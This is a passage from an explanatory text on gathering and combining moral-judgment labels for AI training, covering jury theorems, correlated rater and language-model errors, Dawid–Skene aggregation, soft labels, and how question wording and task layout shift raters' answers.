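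Whether a correct answer exists depends on what the labels are meant to estimate. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that the theorem does not require moral realism. The correct answer can be a fact that a society has constructed, provided that it was settled before the vote. For questions that may have no correct answer, Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, suggest the more modest standard of whatever an infinitely large population would choose by majority vote. A vote among raters is then an estimate of that larger vote. But if the question is slanted, this standard would count the population's slanted answer as correct, so a project that adopts it has to specify the question as well as the population.

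When a question is vague, raters may not all be judging the same thing. Some may take "Was it wrong of the nurse?" to be about the act, while others take it to be about whether she deserves blame. Someone who thinks she did the wrong thing for forgivable reasons could answer either way. The majority verdict then depends partly on how many raters chose each reading, and adding raters only measures that mixture more precisely.

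p must exceed one half for the particular case being labelled. When the target is the majority verdict, this holds if raters are a random sample of the population, the wording is neutral, and both sides swap at the same rate, below one half. It can fail if one side swaps more often. Suppose 55% of people think the nurse did wrong but hesitate and swap 30% of the time, while her defenders swap only 5% of the time. Raters then give the label "wrong" only 41% of the time, and adding raters makes the vote more likely to reverse the population's majority verdict. If the target is the correct moral answer, even raters who never swap don't guarantee that p exceeds one half, since whole societies have approved of slavery.

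Average accuracy can be good even when p is below one half on some cases. Sheng and colleagues assume that a rater's accuracy does not depend on the item, which simplifies the mathematics but does not fit moral judgments. A dataset might have a p of 0.80 on four fifths of its cases and 0.35 on the rest, perhaps because the descriptions of those cases leave out something important. Average accuracy is again 0.71, but with eleven raters per case the vote is right on only 82% of cases, compared with 93% when p is 0.71 on every case. It is right on 99% of the ordinary cases and 15% of the misleading ones. Adding more raters slowly lowers the overall figure towards 80%, the share of cases that are not misleading.

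If 65% of raters say "not wrong", the counts alone don't show whether that majority is right or mistaken. Finding out requires other evidence, such as a better sample of the population or a fuller description of the case.

Crowdsourcing workers' errors may not be independent, even though the workers usually never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people who do not influence each other can still make the same errors, because they share evidence, concepts or distracting circumstances. All the raters of the nurse case read the same few sentences, and if those sentences make the family sound desperate for comfort, many raters will be more lenient for the same reason.

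It is also hard to justify assuming both that raters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. For a single case with one wording and one pool of raters, randomly drawn raters do err independently, but their probability p of being right may be below one half. Across all cases, p may be comfortably above one half, but errors are correlated because a misleading case misleads many raters at once.

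Direct influence can do even more damage. Grofman and colleagues consider a large group in which everyone has an accuracy of 0.6 but copies one opinion leader 20% of the time. When the leader is right, each member votes correctly with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, and the majority is almost certainly right. When the leader is wrong, that probability is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly wrong. The group is then no more accurate than its leader. If members had an accuracy of 0.71, they would have to copy the leader about 30% of the time for this to happen. Raters who consult the same chatbot before answering could create the same problem even if they never communicate with each other.

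### Raters of unequal accuracy

The raters in the nurse example differ in accuracy. Those who think she did wrong match the majority verdict 85% of the time, while the others match it only 15% of the time. The formula still works because we draw each rater at random from the same population, which gives every label a 71% chance of matching. Grofman and colleagues report that even when unequal raters are not drawn at random, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that errors are independent and average accuracy stays above one half.

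In small groups, the best rater may do better alone. Consider three raters who err independently. The vote and the best rater give different verdicts only when the other two agree with each other against him. The vote is therefore better if, in those disagreements, the other two are more likely to be right than he is. In terms of odds, this means

p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) > p₃/(1 − p₃)

where p₃ is the accuracy of the best rater. Shapley and Grofman give an example with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The odds of the two weaker raters are 1.22 and 1.5, and their product, 1.83, is less than the best rater's 2.33. The vote is right 67% of the time, which is worse than his 70%. If the weakest rater improves from 0.55 to 0.65, the product rises to 2.79 and the vote is right 72% of the time. Two raters can thus improve on a third who is better than either of them, which is the main point of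 Feld and Grofman, in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*.

Sheng and colleagues work out the case of three evenly spaced accuracies, p − d, p and p + d. With p = 0.71, the break-even gap d is about 0.09:

| Accuracy of the three raters | Majority vote | Best rater alone |
|---|---|---|
| 66%, 71%, 76% | 80% | 76% |
| 62%, 71%, 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 55%, 71%, 87% | 81% | 87% |

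Using the best rater requires knowing who that is. Grofman and colleagues describe a way to rank raters without an answer key, by counting how often each one agrees with the majority. This is a sensible way to find skilled raters for factual questions, but for moral questions it finds people with conventional views. That may be fine if the target is the majority verdict, but a rater who sincerely defends the nurse would rank lower for answering honestly. A project could also keep every rater and give the more accurate ones greater weight, which is one way to combine several labels into one.

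### Averaging graded ratings

If raters use a graded scale, a project can average their ratings instead of counting votes. Suppose raters score each case from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong). Each rating is the sum of the case's value and an error specific to that answer. The reliability of a single rating, R₁, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. If errors are independent, the correlation between two raters' scores across many cases estimates R₁.

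Averaging n ratings divides the error variance by n and leaves the differences between cases intact. The reliability of the average is therefore

Rₙ = nR₁ / (1 + (n − 1)R₁)

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of several ratings. As with votes, the first few added raters help most. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, a single rating has a reliability of 0.30, an average of five has 0.68, and an average of ten has 0.81. Reaching 0.90 takes 21 raters.

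The formula also applies to repeated answers from one person. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between people's ratings of the same dilemma a week apart, so averaging the two ratings would raise their reliability to 2 × 0.66 / 1.66 = 0.80. This figure measures how reliably the ratings distinguish people who approve of the act from people who do not. Averaging over raters instead helps distinguish worse acts from less bad ones.

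Lasting differences in severity between raters can distort comparisons when different people rate different cases. If harsh raters happen to receive the nurse's case and lenient raters receive another, the nurse will look worse by comparison. A correlation between two raters who both score every case does not detect these differences, because adding one point to all of one rater's scores leaves the correlation unchanged. An estimate of R₁ from such a pair would therefore be too high for the project as a whole.

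A misreading that all raters share also inflates the calculated reliability, because the correlation treats it as a real difference between cases.

### How many raters a crowd is worth

The cost of shared errors can be expressed as an effective number of raters: how many independent raters would give an equally precise average. Write σ² for the variance of each rater's error and r for the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The error variance of an average of n ratings is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while for m independent raters it is σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

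effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r. With r = 0.1, a crowd of any size is equivalent to no more than ten independent raters. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analyzed such limits for information sources in general and called them remarkably low.

| Error correlation (r) | 3 raters | 11 raters | 100 raters | Upper limit |
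|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The r in the effective number measures agreement in error, so a high value is bad. The Spearman–Brown formula looks similar, but its R₁ measures agreement about real differences between cases, which should be high. Researchers see only the ratings, so they can't separate the two kinds of agreement without some independent knowledge of the target.

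The effective number is only a rough guide for majority votes. In the dataset with misleading cases, errors correlate at about 0.16 across cases, so the effective number never exceeds about six. Six independent raters with p = 0.71 would be right 85% of the time if they settled ties by a coin toss, but the vote in that dataset never gets above 82%. In a dataset where p is 0.6 on half of the cases and 0.9 on the other half, errors correlate at 0.12 because raters tend to fail together on the hard cases. But p is above one half everywhere, so a large enough vote will get every case right. Adding raters can therefore make up for shared difficulty, but it may never bring the vote to the target when raters share a misjudgment.

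*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured correlated errors among language models. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the main test, 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Difficulty shared across the models explained only about 7% of this shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

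These were not moral questions, but the panel did no better when Kohli asked it to pick the better of two chatbot responses, a task closer to the labels that train reward models. On that task, the nine judges were worth about two independent ones. Using models from different companies helped little, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from two companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Replacing eleven human raters of the nurse with eleven language models would therefore probably yield fewer than eleven independent opinions.

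People did better in the same study. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 between raters' errors. But the comparison favors people because the study used their majority view as the answer key, so a misunderstanding shared by most raters would have counted as correct. The true correlation could be higher, particularly on moral questions, where a whole culture may share a bias.

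Some of the causes of correlation are the same for people and models. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu model experts who form opinions by weighing the same pieces of information. In their model, two experts' opinions correlate more strongly when they weigh the information similarly and when the pieces of information tend to point the same way. Moral raters also weigh features such as deception, intention and harm, and a narrow pool of raters is likely to weigh them similarly. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues' English-speaking raters may share views about honesty at a deathbed that are less common elsewhere.

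Raters can also make the same error because they were given the same instructions. If a project tells all its raters to judge honesty and ignore consequences, many who would have excused the nurse will condemn her. A slanted wording or a detail missing from the description can also shift many raters' labels in the same direction, as can a hospital scandal in the news during the week of labeling. A project can guard against the effect of such news by collecting its labels over several weeks.

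However, reducing the correlation between raters doesn't always improve their average. In Broomell and Budescu's model, adding random noise to the experts' opinions also makes them less correlated. People who click at random make independent errors, but their average is still worthless. The effective number counts raters of a given quality, so it doesn't measure how good they are.

It helps to add competent raters whose errors come from different sources. Broomell and Budescu summarize a 1978 analysis in which Hogarth found that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation can be more valuable than adding the most accurate individuals. For moral labels, this could mean recruiting through several platforms, regions and age groups within the population whose view is the target. With eleven raters, lowering the error correlation from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the effective number of raters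 from 5.5 to 7.3. Reaching 7.3 at the old correlation would take about 25 raters.

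## Turning several labels into one training signal

A learning algorithm needs a target for each case, so a project that has collected several labels per case must combine them. It can keep only the majority verdict, give some raters' votes more weight than others, or use the share of raters who chose each label as a soft label. The choice matters mainly when raters disagree.

### Three ways to combine the same labels

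Suppose four raters judge five invented cases, answering "wrong" (W) or "not wrong" (N). Anna and Ben hold common views. Carl skims the text. Dora reads carefully and believes it is not wrong to comfort people at a deathbed with a lie.

| Case | Anna | Ben | Carl | Dora | Majority vote | Weighted vote for "wrong" | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse tells a family that a dying patient felt no pain, though he did | W | W | N | N | tie | 57% | 0.50 |
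| A son tells his dying mother that his brother is on his way, though he isn't | W | W | W | N | wrong | 79% | 0.75 |
| A driver dents a parked car and leaves | W | W | W | W | wrong | 100% | 1.00 |
| A guest leaves a dull party early | N | N | W | N | not wrong | 21% | 0.25 |
| A woman gives away a sweater that no longer fits | N | N | N | N | not wrong | 0% | 0.00 |

The weighted vote needs an estimate of each rater's accuracy. We have no answer key, so we compare each rater with the majority on the four cases that have a majority. Anna and Ben agree with it every time and get a weight of 1. Carl and Dora agree three times out of four and get 0.75. In the nurse's case, "wrong" therefore wins by 2 to 1.5, with 57% of the total weight.

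These weights are crude. If raters err independently and we know their accuracies, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)). That is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, and zero for someone who is right half the time. The procedure is also somewhat circular. We estimated accuracy from the majority's verdicts, but the weights can change those verdicts, and then we have to estimate the accuracies again.

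### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for estimating the true answers and the raters' error rates together when neither is known. They were working on a medical problem in which several doctors take a patient's history and their records differ. For a yes-or-no question, each rater has two error rates, because someone who rarely overlooks a wrong act may still condemn many innocent ones.

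We first **guess the answers** by treating each act's vote share as the probability that it is wrong: 0.50, 0.75, 1.00, 0.25 and 0. These add up to 2.5, so the starting guess is that half of the five acts are wrong.

**Estimate each rater's error rates.** Anna said "wrong" about the nurse, the son and the driver. Their probabilities of being wrong add up to 2.25, and 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%, so we estimate that she condemns 90% of wrong acts. The probabilities that these three acts are *not* wrong add up to 0.75, and 0.75 / 2.5 = 30%, so we estimate that she also condemns 30% of acts that are not wrong. The same sums for the others give:

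| Rater | Says "wrong" when the act is wrong | Says "wrong" when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben | 90% | 30% |
| Carl | 80% | 40% |
| Dora | 40% | 0% |

**Re-estimate the answers.** Anna's "wrong" is three times as likely if the nurse did wrong as if she did not (90% against 30%), so it multiplies the odds by 3. Ben's does the same. Carl's "not wrong" has a probability of 20% if she did wrong and 60% if she did not, which divides the odds by 3. For Dora's "not wrong" the figures are 60% and 100%, which multiplies the odds by 0.6. Starting from even odds,

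1 × 3 × 3 × ⅓ × 0.6 = 1.8

and odds of 1.8 are a probability of 1.8 / 2.8 = 0.64. The son's probability rises from 0.75 to 0.92, and the party guest's falls from 0.25 to 0.02.

The calculation then repeats, with the new probabilities giving new error rates, which give new probabilities. Over three rounds, the nurse's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.64, then 0.90, then 0.99, so a tied vote becomes a near-certainty without any new labels. Five cases are far too few to justify such confidence, and real projects use hundreds or thousands. Dawid and Skene described this kind of calculation, called expectation–maximization (EM), as a "slow but sure" way to reach the best-fitting estimates.

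When a question has a correct answer, the method can do much better than counting votes. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, which used it to label word senses, gives an example in which two raters choose category 1 and a third, the most accurate, chooses category 2. Category 2 is four times as common, and the method gives category 1 a probability of only 11%. If the categories were equally common, the probability would be 34%. A moral dataset made up mostly of harmless acts would likewise pull doubtful cases towards "not wrong". The paper also shows that a rater who says "wrong" 90% of the time regardless of the case has no effect on the result, because that rater's label is equally likely whichever answer is correct.

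Later methods keep the loop but change parts of it. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) reaches similar results in fewer rounds. Dawid and Skene's model also sorts items into classes, which is a poor fit if the quality being judged is a matter of degree, as wrongness may be. *AGORA* (2026), which combines scores from language models acting as judges, addresses this weakness.

### When a minority view looks like error

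The method assumes that each case has one true answer and that every departure from it is an error. It estimates each rater's accuracy from how well the raters agree with one another, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels". In our table, the final estimates rate Anna and Ben as perfectly accurate. Carl's "not wrong" and Dora's each multiply the odds against the nurse by two thirds, even though Carl was inattentive and Dora gave her considered opinion.

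More data would not stop the method from discounting Dora's labels. Suppose that, in a large dataset, half of the acts that most people condemn are comforting lies, and every rater has a swap error of 10%. Raters like Anna condemn 90% of the acts that most people condemn. Raters like Dora condemn 90% of the other wrongs but only 10% of the lies, so the method estimates that they detect 50% of wrong acts. Everyone condemns 10% of harmless acts. A "wrong" from Anna therefore multiplies the odds that an act is wrong by 9, and a "wrong" from Dora multiplies them by 5. The method also discounts Dora's label for the driver who dented the car, although she is as reliable as Anna on that subject.

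Discounting Dora's labels on comforting lies is justified if the target is the majority verdict, but not if it is the population's proportions or each rater's own view. Discounting her labels on dented cars isn't justified for any of these targets.

The assumption of independent errors can also fail in the opposite direction. A small group whose members always answer alike will look more accurate than a larger group whose members make random slips, so the small group's view can override the majority's.

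In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the method to moral judgments by language models. The models scored 42,501 dilemmas from an internet forum between 0 and 1 for acceptability under five ethical theories. When the researchers added a fake rater that gave every dilemma a random 0 or 1, a plain average followed the fake rater more closely than it followed any real model, while the version weighted by reliability was barely affected.

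They then took the model furthest from the consensus, Llama 2 13B, and adjusted its internal representations of the words for two theories to bring it closer to the consensus. On duty-based ethics, its agreement with the consensus rose from 38 to 59 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Yuan and colleagues say that such dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, and they want to distinguish plausible dissent from conceptual misunderstanding. But they identify misunderstanding by distance from the consensus, so they could also end up correcting a model that held Dora's view. They take successful realignment as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. Realignment shows that the consensus has a pattern a model can learn, but a shared prejudice would have one too. When they used four Llama models that agreed poorly with one another, the adjustment made agreement worse.

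Other projects avoid the problem by dropping divided items. *DialToM* (2026), which tests whether models can infer what the speakers in a dialogue will do, used Dawid–Skene and kept only 54% of the items in its harder task. This filter makes sense for a test with right answers, but it would remove the nurse example from a moral dataset. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares people's and models' ethical judgments, calls its majority label a "pragmatic comparison point" rather than moral truth, but still excludes items without a majority from the affected scores.

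### Models with room for more than one view

The problem comes from assuming that each case has a single answer, and a model doesn't have to assume this. For example, it can sort raters into groups and let each group have its own answer to every case. The same loop estimates which group each rater belongs to, each group's answers, and how often raters disagree with their own group. With enough raters like Dora, the model would find a group that excuses comforting lies, and her labels would match that group's answers perfectly.

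With only four raters, however, the model can put Carl in a group of his own that considers it wrong to leave a party early. A model flexible enough to represent any dissent can also represent carelessness as a moral outlook. We can tell the two apart by checking whether a rater's past labels help predict later ones. If Dora has a view about comforting lies, her past labels help predict how she will label the next one, whereas Carl's past slips don't help predict his next slip.

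Age, gender and similar traits are an uncertain basis for grouping raters. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analyzed ratings of harmful language. In the two datasets it analyzed as a whole, on offensiveness and hate speech, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals. Some traits mattered in combination with the text. For instance, hateful words raised offensiveness scores more among older raters than among younger ones. The patterns varied between datasets, so inferring groups from the raters' answers seems safer.

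Another approach is to predict each rater's labels separately. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, did this with about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained raters had labelled for moral values such as care, fairness and purity. Most tweets had three or four labels. The researchers added a layer with separate parameters for each rater to the language model BERT, and tested the model on tweets it had not seen. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a given label's uses that the model finds with the share of its finds that are right (100 is perfect).

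| Model | Average F1 on individual raters' labels |
|---|---|
| No information about the rater | 62.6 |
| Each rater has a general leaning towards or against each label | 66.8 |
| Each rater has a full set of weights for reading the text | 72.8 |

No model can predict purely random disagreement, so some of the raters' disagreement must have been systematic. The gains were largest for purity and authority, at 17 and 14 points, and smallest for fairness, at 5. But raters may be predictable simply because they use a label sparingly, not because they have a distinctive moral outlook. Ren and colleagues found that counts of how often each rater used each label worked about as well as the learned leanings. The raters also worked on different topics, so a rater's identity may have given the model some information about the tweets.

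The most detailed model did much worse than one trained on combined labels when its predictions for all 23 raters were averaged into a single label per tweet. It had to guess how raters would judge topics they had never labeled. Earlier work on medical images points to a possible fix. In *Let's agree to disagree*, Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict both the consensus label and each of six raters' labels for small brain lesions, and penalized it when the average of the predicted raters' labels differed from the predicted consensus. This worked better than learning the consensus alone.

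Separate predictions also let developers choose whose views to combine. Munir and colleagues describe "jury learning", in which a developer specifies the make-up of a panel and the model predicts the panel's verdict. Changing the panel changed 14% of the decisions about whether comments were toxic. The developer must then defend the choice of panel, whereas developers who take a majority vote among whoever signed up leave that choice unexamined.

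### How a model learns from soft labels

Soft labels represent minority views more simply, without identifying who holds them. Let s be the share of raters who say "wrong" and q the probability that the model gives to "wrong". Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

−[s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)]

which is smallest when q = s. A majority label is the special case in which s is 0 or 1. Suppose 80% of raters condemn the nurse and the model currently says 0.9. With the majority label, training pushes the model up towards 1. With the soft label, it pushes the model down towards 0.8.

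Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) explain in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* that software that accepts only definite labels can do the same thing with weighted copies. The nurse's case would go into the training set twice, once as "wrong" with a weight of 0.8 and once as "not wrong" with a weight of 0.2. They tested this on eight standard datasets, none of them about moral questions, where each item had one correct answer and the label errors were artificial and random. When each label was right 60% of the time and each item had five labels, soft labels did better than majority labels on all eight datasets. At that accuracy, the majority of five is wrong about a third of the time, but a soft label at least shows how close the vote was. When labels were right 80% of the time, the advantage disappeared.

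The labels in those experiments contained errors but no real disagreement. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, used items on which people do disagree: whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and what a hard-to-recognize picture shows. They trained otherwise similar models on soft labels and on majority labels. They then compared each model's probabilities with the raters' proportions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

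| Task | Labels per item | Accuracy with majority labels | Accuracy with soft labels | Change in divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | −13% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | −16% |
| Pictures | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | −32% |

The paper gives 32% as the average reduction in divergence, but the reductions it reports average about 20%. Some reduction is expected, because soft-label training minimizes this divergence. The more informative finding is that accuracy in predicting the majority label did not fall, and on inference it improved. The models' uncertainty was still only weakly related to the raters' disagreement. On inference, the correlation between them rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

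In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) studied hate speech and abusive language, which are closer to moral judgment, along with irony and political stance. They trained two language models on each of the four tasks. Training on soft labels rather than majority labels brought predictions closer to the raters' proportions in all eight comparisons and raised the F1 score in seven. The exception was on abusive language, where raters disagreed least. Accuracy rose in five, fell in two and stayed the same in one.

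The largest gain, from an F1 score of about 48 to 71 or 72 on hate speech, should be interpreted with some caution. Only 9% of the posts counted as hateful, so a model that called every post harmless would score about 48. The models trained on majority labels had therefore learned almost nothing about hate speech. Soft labels prevented this failure, perhaps because they keep the minority votes for "hateful" on many posts that the majority judged harmless, but a better-tuned majority-label model might have narrowed the gap.

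The benefit probably depends on how ambiguous the items really are. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found a larger gain on deliberately ambiguous images of digits than on ordinary ones. There is less direct evidence for moral verdicts, since these experiments mostly concern how people classify text or pictures.

Soft labels also change how researchers test models. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* poses each dilemma to a language model once for each human verdict, then compares the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. If 80% of people condemn the nurse and the model condemns her every time, the model agrees with the majority but overstates the share who condemn her by 20 percentage points.

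### Cases that divide people

The main objection to redundancy is that it seems to fail on the items that need it most, those that divide people. If people are split over whether the nurse did wrong, a tenth or hundredth label will not settle the question. If 52% of people condemn her, even a vote among 100 raters who make no slips will match the majority view only about two thirds of the time. Requesting labels until raters agree might never end. Ipeirotis and colleagues found a similar problem when they sent new labels to the items with the most mixed answers. Most of the new labels went to a small set of items, while items on which the first few raters had agreed on the wrong answer received no more.

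The objection holds for verdicts, but more labels do measure the division of opinion more precisely. For an evenly split case, the margin of error on each side's share is about 31 percentage points with 10 labels, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400. So 100 labels may not reliably identify the larger side, but they are more than enough to show that opinion is nowhere near 80 to 20. A soft label uses the share itself, so mistaking 52% for 48% does little harm, whereas with a majority label the same mistake reverses the training target.

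Random swaps pull shares towards an even split, so they distort soft labels most on cases that hardly anyone disputes and little on cases that are already split almost evenly.

Even an exact proportion can be ambiguous. An even split could reflect two groups with firm opposing views, general indecision, or different guesses about details the story leaves out. Collecting one label from each of a thousand people would not show which. Asking some of them again on another day would reveal indecision, and adding detail to the story would reduce the guesswork.

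## Asking about one case in several wordings and on several scales

If every rater answers the same question about a case, any slant in that question ends up in every label. No method of combining the labels can remove it, because the labels don't show how people would have answered a different question. Asking in more than one format provides that information.

### Why more labels cannot remove a slant

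A slanted question may not sway raters with firm views, but most of those it does sway move in the same direction. Averaging does not remove this shared shift, so collecting more labels with the same wording only narrows the margin of error around the slanted figure.

The nurse examples have so far assumed a neutral question. With 80% of people against her and a swap error of 15%, 71% of the labels were "wrong". Suppose that this 71% came from asking "Is it wrong?", and that a second project asks the same population "Is it permissible?" and only 46% of its raters answer no. Random swaps cannot explain the difference, because if both sides swap equally often, swaps pull a share towards one half but never past it, and so would not turn 80% into 46%.

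| Raters per wording | "Is it wrong?": chance that the majority condemns her | "Is it permissible?": chance that the majority excuses her |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 93% | 61% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 99.4% |

The two projects would reach the same verdict by chance about 40% of the time with 11 raters each, but almost never with 1,001 each. The larger samples would also make their contradictory verdicts look more reliable.

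Pooling equal numbers of labels from the two wordings gives 58.5%. The result depends on the mix, since a project with twice as many labels from "Is it wrong?" would get 62.7%. Suppose, for the moment, that 58.5% is what a neutral question would have produced. Write d for the distance between that figure and the share p that a slanted wording produces. With n raters, the expected squared error is

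d² + p(1 − p)/n

For "Is it wrong?", d is 0.125. With 100 raters, the slant accounts for 88% of the squared error, and adding raters reduces only the other 12%.

The 25-point gap is invented, and one large experiment on people found much smaller effects of wording. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) asked 740 Americans how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 9, with statements that 15 morally ambiguous acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The average rating ranged only from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". Wording mattered more for disgusting acts, which people judged more leniently if the statement included "morally" (3.37 against 4.09), but even those averages were on the same side of the midpoint.

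However, all of these statements expressed disapproval, so the experiment did not test a change as large as the one from "wrong" to "permissible". When opinion on a case is closely divided, even a small shift can reverse the majority.

### What different formats can reveal

If raters are asked both "Is it wrong?" and "Is it permissible?", a rater who condemns the nurse has to answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A general tendency to say yes raises condemnation on the first and lowers it on the second, so it shows up as a gap between the two condemnation rates. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) tests language models in several languages and balances its questions between two opposite terms.

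A gap can have other causes, though. O'Hara and colleagues cite a meta-analysis showing that people are reluctant to forbid things but readily decline to allow them, although the two are logically equivalent. The terms may also differ in meaning. *It's not right but it's permitted* (Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, 2017) questioned treating moral terms as synonyms. Comparing opposed wordings also does not reveal a slant they share. If the case description calls the nurse's words a "lie", that word may influence the answers to both questions.

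Reversing the order of the options tests whether raters favor a position. Half of the raters see "yes" above "no" and the other half see the reverse, or a scale runs from "not wrong" to "extremely wrong" for some raters and the other way for others. The words are identical, so any difference beyond chance comes from their position. This detects raters who always click the upper button, but it does not test the effect of the wording. Raters who do not notice that a scale is reversed record the opposite of what they think, which adds to the swap error.

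Raters can also compare two cases instead of scoring each. They might say whether the nurse's lie was worse than the lie told by the son who assured his dying mother that his brother was on his way. People can differ widely in how they use a scale, and comparison avoids this problem. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both ways. On a five-point scale, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores, and at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs.

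But comparisons only put cases in order. Even a perfect ranking of ten lies wouldn't show whether raters think any of them was wrong. A forced choice can also suggest a preference that people would reject if given the option. In the Moral Machine experiment, visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car should kill, and their choices seemed to show that they valued some lives above others. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to the forced choice. When they added an option to treat people equally, it was usually the most common answer.

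A project must also decide whether to show each rater every format or give each format to a separate group. Using the same raters takes fewer people because their lasting views cancel out of the comparison. Suppose opinion is close to evenly split, the swap error is 15%, and one wording draws 5 percentage points more condemnation than the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a project would need about 800 raters who each answer both wordings. With separate groups, it would need about 1,570 raters per wording.

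If the same raters answer every wording, they remember their earlier answers. A rater who has just called the nurse's lie wrong may say it isn't permissible so that he doesn't look inconsistent, even though he would have called it permissible if asked that first. The measured gap is then too small. There is evidence that early answers influence later ones. O'Hara and colleagues gave people three versions of the runaway-trolley dilemma. The average rating was 3.73 when the version that people usually find most acceptable came first and 4.90 when it came last. That difference is about three times the average gap between "wrong" and "blameworthy" across all 15 acts.

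Asking each question of a separate group keeps raters' memory of one answer from influencing the other, but it shows only how answers shift overall, not which raters changed theirs. A combined design avoids much of this difficulty by having every rater answer both questions, on different days and in random order. Memory cannot affect a comparison of first answers between raters who started with different questions. If that comparison shows a gap of 25 points but the same person's two answers differ by only 10 on average, people are probably adjusting their second answers to fit their first.

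Another group should answer the same wording twice. If 25% of these raters contradict themselves, compared with 35% of those who see two different wordings, the change in wording can explain only the additional 10 percentage points.

### Experiments with human raters

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, showed that the design of a labeling task can affect the model trained on its labels. They randomly assigned 917 American online workers to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All versions used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, with three labels per tweet. Only the layout and order of the questions differed.

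| Version of the task | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

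The shares varied by about 7 percentage points on each question, even though the definitions never changed. Kern and colleagues suggest several explanations. The hate speech button came first on the single screen, and some workers may have ticked one box and moved on. Seeing both categories together may also have led workers to exaggerate the difference between them. Workers who went through all the tweets twice may have been tired by the second round. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not including a version with the buttons reversed.

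They then trained a separate BERT language model on the labels from each version and tested each model on new tweets labeled in all five versions. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, was 77% to 80% for offensive language and 68% to 70% for hate speech. The models differed more in which tweets they flagged. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between their predictions about offensive language ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, and the model trained on the single-screen version differed most from the others.

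Some of this disagreement may arise because different workers labeled the data for each model. To measure that, the researchers would have had to train two models on labels from separate groups of workers who used the same version of the task. Surprisingly, models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others. No version was clearly best, and Kern and colleagues recommend varying the structure of the task within a project.

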